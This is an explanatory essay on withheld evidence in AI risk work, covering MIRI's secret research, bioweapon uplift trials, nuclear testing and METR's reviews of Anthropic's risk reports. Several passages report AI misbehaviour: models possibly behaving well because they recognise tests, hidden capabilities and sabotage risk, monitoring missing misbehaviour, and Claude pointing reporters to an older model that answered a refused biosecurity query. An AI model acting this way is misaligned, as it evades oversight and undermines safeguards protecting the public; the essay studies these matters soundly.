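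In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI had more to contribute through research in the longer run. The next year Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI has explained at length in public why it expects disaster, but outsiders still know mainly the broad themes of the 2017 research.

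### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, when the new research was beginning. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected training organisation), Taylor (2021) recalled that management told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. The stated reason was that a person on a secret project might have to reveal that it was secret. Researchers were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

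If MIRI applied this rule as Taylor describes, it lost criticism from its own staff as well as from outsiders. If each colleague who knows about a project has an independent 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw, cutting their number from twenty to two lowers the chance that anyone spots the flaw from 64% to about 10%.

One commenter replied that such rules are normal in classified government work. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule protected almost nothing, because it hid only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could learn much about AI from that. MIRI could have let people say that their project was secret without saying more. Taylor's argument seems stronger, because a compartment in a weapons programme at least hides facts that an enemy could use.

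In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor objected that employees and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because MIRI kept the evidence secret too. She recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available. By her account, he would not say what they were but encouraged her to work it out for herself. Soares later said that he had not meant to call this probable and had not expected either of them to produce a working design.

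Soares also replied to Taylor's first post. He believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but thought she had misunderstood several conversations, and said the two of them had often miscommunicated. His examples concerned plans for using advanced AI, and he did not discuss the rule against asking questions.

A more heated dispute concerned Taylor's health. She had a psychotic episode in 2017 and thought MIRI's secrecy, along with constant talk of how much harm a researcher could do, had contributed to it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed a social circle that was hostile to MIRI, and Taylor rejected his explanation. Neither explanation settles whether secrecy made the research worse.

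MIRI tried closed research again on a smaller scale. From September 2022 Soares advised a team of mostly inexperienced researchers, meeting them for about one week in six. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a discussion of how it went, with contributions from other members of the team. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. Thomas Kwa understood that members could share their own ideas freely but needed permission to share Soares's. Since the purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thought, members struggled to tell their own ideas from his, and Kwa says that this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares has said that he left such decisions to the team's leader, though the other members may not have known this.

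Near the end of the year the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher who was by then at another safety organisation. He pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to offer many easy discoveries. This is the clearest evidence from MIRI that secrecy delayed useful criticism, although it concerns a small later project and one member's reaction. Kwa thought the team should have worked in public until it had impressive results, and only then become secretive.

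Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, found the secrecy "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and he blamed poor communication with Soares for cutting its speed by about half. Kwa also said he kept many of his disagreements to himself because Soares became visibly distressed when he thought people were mistaken, a problem that openness alone would not have fixed.

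### Arguing in public

While its technical research stayed private, MIRI began to publish its arguments about why alignment was difficult. In late 2021 it released long written conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. In one, Richard Ngo asked whether the abilities of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, were evidence for the views of Paul Christiano. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a similar view. MIRI published another discussion, held that September between Yudkowsky and a group of invited guests, with some passages removed and most of the guests anonymous.

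In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave more than forty reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone. One of the most important was that people would have to align a dangerously powerful system on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

Christiano replied within weeks. He agreed with much of the list, including the claim that the first critical try has to succeed. But he thought Yudkowsky often moved from this to a different claim, that researchers can't learn much from experiments before that point. Christiano expected them to learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems. He also thought AI could help with alignment research before anyone fully trusted it, because checking a good idea is often easier than having one. Members of DeepMind's alignment team later published how far they agreed with each point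 on Yudkowsky's list.

These critics all found a doubtful step in the argument without needing secret data. But they could not examine MIRI's failed research, which was presumably one source of its pessimism, and they did not persuade Yudkowsky to give up his main conclusion. As with Carlsmith's report and the forecasters of 2024, publication showed people exactly where they disagreed but did not resolve the disagreement.

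It also let Yudkowsky and Christiano make predictions that others could score. After their conversations, Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability Christiano had, so the result counts modestly in his favour. MIRI's closed research gave outsiders no such forecasts to check.

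## Warnings about AI whose evidence is withheld as dangerous

People who warn of a danger sometimes say that the proof is too dangerous to show. Outsiders then have to decide largely on trust whether to restrict a technology. The best-documented case is the claim that AI chatbots help people make biological weapons. Companies first made the claim without publishing their evidence, but researchers have since found ways to test much of it in public.

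### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of its systems. It concluded that AI without safeguards could help an attacker do more than the internet alone could. Anthropic said the effect was probably small but could become a real risk within two to three years. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Congress much the same. Neither statement included the experts' questions, the share of answers that were right, or a comparison with what the same experts could have done using a search engine and a textbook.

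The blogger 1a3orn complained about these gaps in *Propaganda or Science*, after checking every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about open models, which anyone can download and run. 1a3orn wanted evidence that chatbots provide information people cannot easily find elsewhere, and that lacking this information stops people from making weapons. An attacker who lacks the materials or skill would still fail with better information. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence the paper cited, but they rested on "data that no one outside of Anthropic can even see".

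Much of the other evidence came from a classroom exercise with no comparison group. When critics made the same complaint about a similar exercise, the researchers agreed that it did not show that existing open models increased the risk, because nobody had tried the task with Google alone. They still expected future models to increase it. Critics could find this gap because the researchers had published their method, whereas Anthropic's critics could only ask questions.

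An employee of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, replied to 1a3orn that people in the field often have evidence they consider dangerous to share. The employee admitted that people can misread secret examples, and that secrecy makes these errors hard to correct. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for new laws based on secret information should make the rest of its reasoning unusually clear, say what would prove it wrong, and pay trusted opponents to work with it. This standard is reasonable, and Anthropic's 2023 statements did not meet it.

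### Testing the claim in public

Researchers use "uplift" to mean what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do with other sources. Measuring it requires a comparison group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial, published by RAND in 2024, that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a chatbot. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time). But a trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the chatbots dated from the summer of 2023.

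The strongest laboratory evidence comes from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks did not form a usable procedure. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

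Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This result is less reassuring than it seems. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore suggests that the AI of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chance of completing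 a typical task, but it can't show that AI made no difference.

The result looked even less reassuring after a reanalysis in November 2026. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original study had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that the rest lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Bad advice from AI explained part of the failure, and models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes.

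People do much better with AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered questions or wrote code for eight sets of biology tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help.

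One exception was a long virology task, on which participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, since nobody needed help finding it. 1a3orn's question about whether people could get the same information elsewhere still matters.

In the largest trial, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and a contractor, Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which nobody carried out. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had influenced. Before the trial, the researchers decided to call an improvement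 "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and says the new version no longer exceeded the limits.

Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, but neither kind of plan improved enough to count as material under Amazon's rule. A chatbot can therefore give expert-level instructions without making its user much more dangerous than a search engine would.

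### What a trial can reveal

These trials show that researchers can publish most of what a critic needs without publishing a recipe.

| Evidence | What readers could see | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement of 2023 | Hours of expert testing and a general conclusion | Questions, answers and any comparison with the internet |
| Hong and colleagues | Tasks, pass marks, statistical plan, analysis code and results | Participants' conversations and notebooks |
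| Zhang and colleagues | Scores with and without AI on each set of tasks | Operational details |
| Gupta and colleagues | Group sizes, grading scales, decision rule and results for each kind of weapon | The model's name and the attack plans |

Because Active Site published its trial's figures, readers can work out that the trial was too small, which nobody could have done from the statement alone that AI "did not significantly help". An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved the trial's publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on that board, including the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies. Zhang and colleagues accepted that their paper might draw attention to the danger, but argued that hiding the result would leave governments unprepared.

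When a study is only partly published, outsiders cannot find some of its errors. Nobody could have found the problem with the 56 participants from the published results, and SecureBio and RAND, which did find it, had both helped with the original study. Since the materials were harmless, Active Site could presumably have released anonymous notebooks in February for anyone to examine. But because the tasks were harmless, critics can always object that a real weapon would be harder or easier to make.

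Trials are also slow. The newest model in Active Site's trial was six months old when the results appeared. A researcher who worked on the trial wrote for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often do not fit into companies' release schedules. Companies therefore run smaller tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether Beam, a new model, gave a novice more help with planning than Kimi K3, an existing one. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but the report acknowledges that the study was small and its result not statistically significant.

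### What companies say now

Companies now tend to make a more cautious claim than Anthropic did in 2023. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for a company to be careful with its own product, but the claim is very hard to refute because a trial that finds no effect seldom rules one out. A company that relies on this argument should say how small an effect a trial would have to rule out before the company would relax its restrictions.

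Many of the most alarming examples still come from experts who cannot show all their evidence. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, said the chatbot had explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen for fear of inspiring an attack, and he declined to name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. The danger of an attack is a good reason to withhold the pathogen's name, but it does not explain why the public should not know which company made the chatbot.

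The newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts. Some found parts realistic and useful to a skilled attacker, while others doubted that an amateur could follow the instructions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Readers could not judge who was right, and the conversations had no comparison group. The conversations did lead to some changes. Relman's client added safeguards, which he thought insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, said that Anthropic had made Claude refuse to discuss a threat to agriculture. When reporters asked about it, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said the suggestion was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

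Few experts can assess such evidence. Two of those the newspaper quoted, Jens Kuhn and Moritz Hanke, had also served on Active Site's advisory board and its adjudication committee. A group this small may share blind spots, though these overlapping roles are not a sign of bias.

### Nuclear tests under classification

The law decides what AI testers may publish about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models. In the report it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said it did not run its own tests for nuclear risks and did not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gave the company only high-level measurements and advice, so even Anthropic's safety staff had to accept conclusions they could not fully check.

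In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA to build a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The public can know that the classifier exists and roughly how well it did, but not which secret knowledge Claude could supply without it.

The arrangement has strengths. The government's specialists know far more about nuclear weapons than anyone at an AI company, and they do not depend on Anthropic for their income. A company could hardly do the work alone, because it would not know which of its model's answers were correct. Because Restricted Data is "born classified", a company might also break the law if its chatbot produced a bomb design.

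The nuclear scenario in Amazon's public trial covered smuggling material across a border but not building a weapon, so the trial's finding of no significant uplift does not show whether AI can help with bomb design. The NNSA could still publish how many people tested each model, whether they compared it with open sources, and whether the company fixed the problems they found. The Drell panel gave Congress a comparable account of the safety of nuclear weapons.

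### Secret reasons for expecting AI soon

The dispute over forecasts of AGI concerns secret arguments more than secret data. In a 2019 post called "The AI Timelines Scam", the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because it thought publishing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

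Taylor argued that predicting advanced AI will arrive soon attracts money and attention, which gives people a motive to believe it, and that secrecy protects such forecasts from criticism. She did not think most people were consciously lying. Someone well regarded in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments in case this sped up AI development. She compared the forecasts to the missile gap, which she called an Air Force lie. The comparison is weaker than she thought, because for most of that episode nobody had the photographs that could have shown whether the gap existed.

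A commenter who worked at MIRI, but was speaking for himself, defended some secrecy. He gave the example of a researcher who expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together. Explaining the forecast would reveal that combination to everyone. He added that if a person has five reasons and can share only three, readers may assume those three are the whole case. He still thought private discussion was much better than none, because a colleague might know that someone had already tried the combination and failed.

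Another commenter proposed a compromise in which forecasters would publish their probabilities, say what share of their reasoning they were withholding, and explain the rest. If the share works as a weight in an average, readers can calculate what probability the secret reasons imply. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by a certain date, her public reasons alone imply 30%, and her secret reasons carry 40% of the weight. The secret reasons must then imply 80%, because 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. Readers can consider whether anything she might plausibly know would justify that figure, and can score the forecast later. The same commenter pointed out that secret reasoning is less dangerous to publish if it is likely to be wrong, and that forecasts about technology are often wrong.

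The number itself might give something away, since rivals can infer from a very confident forecast that there is something to find. One participant recalled that the Soviet Union had copied the American space shuttle because its stated purpose made so little sense that Soviet officials suspected a secret one. Taylor suggested that someone both sides trust could read the secret argument and report how dangerous it was. She refused to believe people who would not explain even in general terms why a subject was too dangerous to discuss. Another reader objected that this would punish honest researchers for knowing something dangerous.

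AI has advanced so quickly since 2019 that forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon now look much better than they did. This does not show that the secret reasons for them were good, because a forecaster can be right by luck or for public reasons, and outsiders cannot compare the hidden argument with what happened.

### How much a hidden proof should count

A warning with hidden evidence is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the same people would give a warning if there were no danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that an organisation would warn of it 90% of the time if it were. If the danger were not real, the organisation would still warn of it 30% of the time, because it had misread its data or wanted funding. After hearing the warning, the outsider should put the chance at (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 25%.

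Now suppose an independent expert who is right 90% of the time reads the secret evidence. If the expert supports the warning, the chance rises to 75%. If the expert rejects it, the chance falls to about 4%. The numbers are invented, but they show why one trustworthy reader's verdict can be more informative than several further warnings from people with the same motives who have seen the same data.

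Believing a false warning about open models could deprive researchers of useful tools for years, and they would have no way to show that it was false. People may also dismiss a true warning because it sounds like an excuse for keeping control of a profitable technology. The biological warnings may still be right despite Active Site's result. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Active Site's trial also tested novices, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, since they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

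A 25% chance of a catastrophe is enough to justify precautions that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. Anthropic's small trials, which Zhang and colleagues say found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company can loosen those safeguards if better evidence shows they are unnecessary. A law against releasing open models would affect many more people and be much harder to undo, so legislators should have someone independent read the evidence before passing one.

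## Company risk reports and evaluators who see the withheld parts

Since October 2025 the evaluator METR has read passages that Anthropic cut from its public risk reports and has published its assessments of the company's case. Anthropic offers this as a partial substitute for publication. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's reports and a longer investigation of its own. These are the best evidence so far on whether giving a few people access can replace publication.

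### What a risk report contains

A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that Claude models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. Other claims concern what would limit the damage if a model turned out to be misaligned. The report also lists ways its case could fail and includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted.

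Outsiders can criticise this argument much more easily than the bare statement about biological weapons that Anthropic made in 2023. They can ask whether the eight claims together support the conclusion, and dispute the wording of each one. But they cannot check the internal tests and incidents that Anthropic relied on when it judged a claim "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the report's security sections. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models now scored too well on its best tests for the results to be informative. In the part on chemical and biological weapons, it disclosed a gap in a classifier that it had failed to notice for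 eleven months. Nobody outside the company could have found that gap from its earlier reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was pleasantly surprised that the company had admitted so much, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot check this, but an evaluator who sees the withheld parts might be able to.

METR, based in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do without human help and investigates whether companies could lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. These companies have also given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text they use to measure and charge for model use. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a fee from Anthropic,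 though it still needs the company's permission to see withheld material.

### The first three reviews

In its first report of this kind, a pilot in the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts from Anthropic with and without the redactions and obtained further evidence. METR judged the redactions justified and accepted the conclusion, though it thought some of the reasoning might be overconfident.

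The verdict on the redactions was useful because readers of the public version can see that a passage is missing but can't tell whether the argument depends on it. But METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a company trying to game the review. It was checking whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence, and it mostly had to assume that Anthropic had presented the evidence honestly.

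The second review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. Anthropic let METR read five passages missing from the public version. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly and agreed that the risk was low. It worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well partly because the model recognised that it was being tested, and that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour. In the full review, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, so it did not depend entirely on Anthropic's figures.

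In May 2026 METR found for the first time that a report did not support its own conclusion. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Claude model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 employees about their use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

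The miscount did little harm by itself. If 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered no, as many as 17% of the whole staff might still have answered yes if asked, at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 5%. With 15 answers, the limit rises only to 18%. The small sample was a much bigger problem, and anyone who knew its size could have complained about it. But a reader with only the report's summary of the survey could not have found the miscount.

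METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it. Raising this objection required no secret evidence. Six months later, METR estimated that such a speedup was happening at Anthropic.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. The public's experience with the model therefore helped make up for evidence missing from the company's argument, which it could not do for a model that a company used only internally.

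Anthropic planned to revise the report after the review. METR wrote a second review that took the planned changes into account, but it recommended that people read the original, which assessed the report as METR first received it. This was good practice because it kept the mistakes on the record. In the updated review, METR (2026) noted that the report had no specific redactions to assess but relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey. METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. A company can therefore withhold a great deal without any redactions to show readers where evidence is missing.

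### A low risk because of limited ability

The review of 20 October 2026 was much more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the eight claims in the August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. In response to the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method but kept all its conclusions.

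METR's best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR and Anthropic both concluded that the risk was low, but for different reasons. Someone who heard only that they agreed would have badly misunderstood the situation, because the reasons mattered more than the conclusion for what Anthropic should do next. If good safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if the models' limited ability keeps it low, the conclusion becomes less secure with each improvement, and Anthropic was improving its models quickly.

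Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions made the company look better, whether or not anyone intended that. Outsiders could not have discovered this on their own, and this case is the strongest argument in the series for letting an evaluator read the private version.

The veto is harder to assess. Anthropic evidently did not use it to suppress criticism in October, since it allowed a harsh review to appear in full. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews the company allowed and cannot know whether it blocked others.

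Anthropic had by then agreed to different terms for later work. On 15 October it announced that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six had company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, says that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still require some redactions, but in return METR could tell the public whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

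### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published the first results of this deeper access on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

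METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one with a clear test of success, like making a program pass its checks. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Much of the published case rests on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models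 are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, other factors alone would have raised it only to 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other human factors had probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

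Internal data affected the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) He thought that argument no longer worked once the unreleased models were included. An outside analyst with excellent methods but only public data could therefore have got this wrong, much as analysts without clearances could not see the satellite photographs that disproved the missile gap.

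Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because competitors could use the confidential material to speed up their own work. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

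Withholding the list of bottlenecks is an especially serious loss. According to Lorica's summary, METR found nothing obvious that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year, and this may matter more to the public than the estimate of current speed. A critic would want to know which obstacles METR considered and why it dismissed them. Experts elsewhere might know of others, but they can't tell whether METR overlooked any without seeing its list.

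METR did not present the hidden evidence as decisive. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the headline estimate as the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that not all of them shared it. It matters a great deal who reads evidence this ambiguous. One honest reader is enough to confirm a single number in a file, but another team could easily reach a different judgment from the same interviews, forecasts and partial measurements.

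Anthropic had faced the same difficulty earlier in the year, when it attributed a sudden improvement in its models to human research and not to help from AI. It conceded that this was the part of its evidence it could least substantiate in public. Readers had to take the company's word for it, just as they had to take METR's word in November that AI was mostly the cause.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. A description of a training method that halved the computing power needed would be valuable to every competitor, and people who fear a race between AI companies should be reluctant to see it published. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. They can at least use METR's table to see what kinds of evidence to ask for.

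### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of the August report's claims about automated research. Anthropic had shown METR the private version, so METR could compare it with the public one.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

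The public sentence was not a lie, since 1.97 is below two and Anthropic believed that the true figure was probably lower. But the company had removed its doubt from the version most people would read, and the firmer claim spread. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic might have had a commercial reason to hide the exact figure, but it's hard to see how a competitor would have gained anything from the words "though we may be wrong about this".

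The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of the investigation and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

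On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement came five days after METR's criticism, so the review may have contributed to it, but the company did not accept METR's point about the July models.

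METR's correction came twelve weeks after the August report, a short time compared with the sixteen years Sandia's engineers waited for action on unsafe bombs. But at the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those twelve weeks as it previously made in more than five months, and the models METR had reviewed were no longer the ones that mattered most.

### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

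On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, the head of Anthropic's British and Irish operations, to ask for material that Anthropic had redacted. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne wanted the full text by 4 December or a justification for each redaction.

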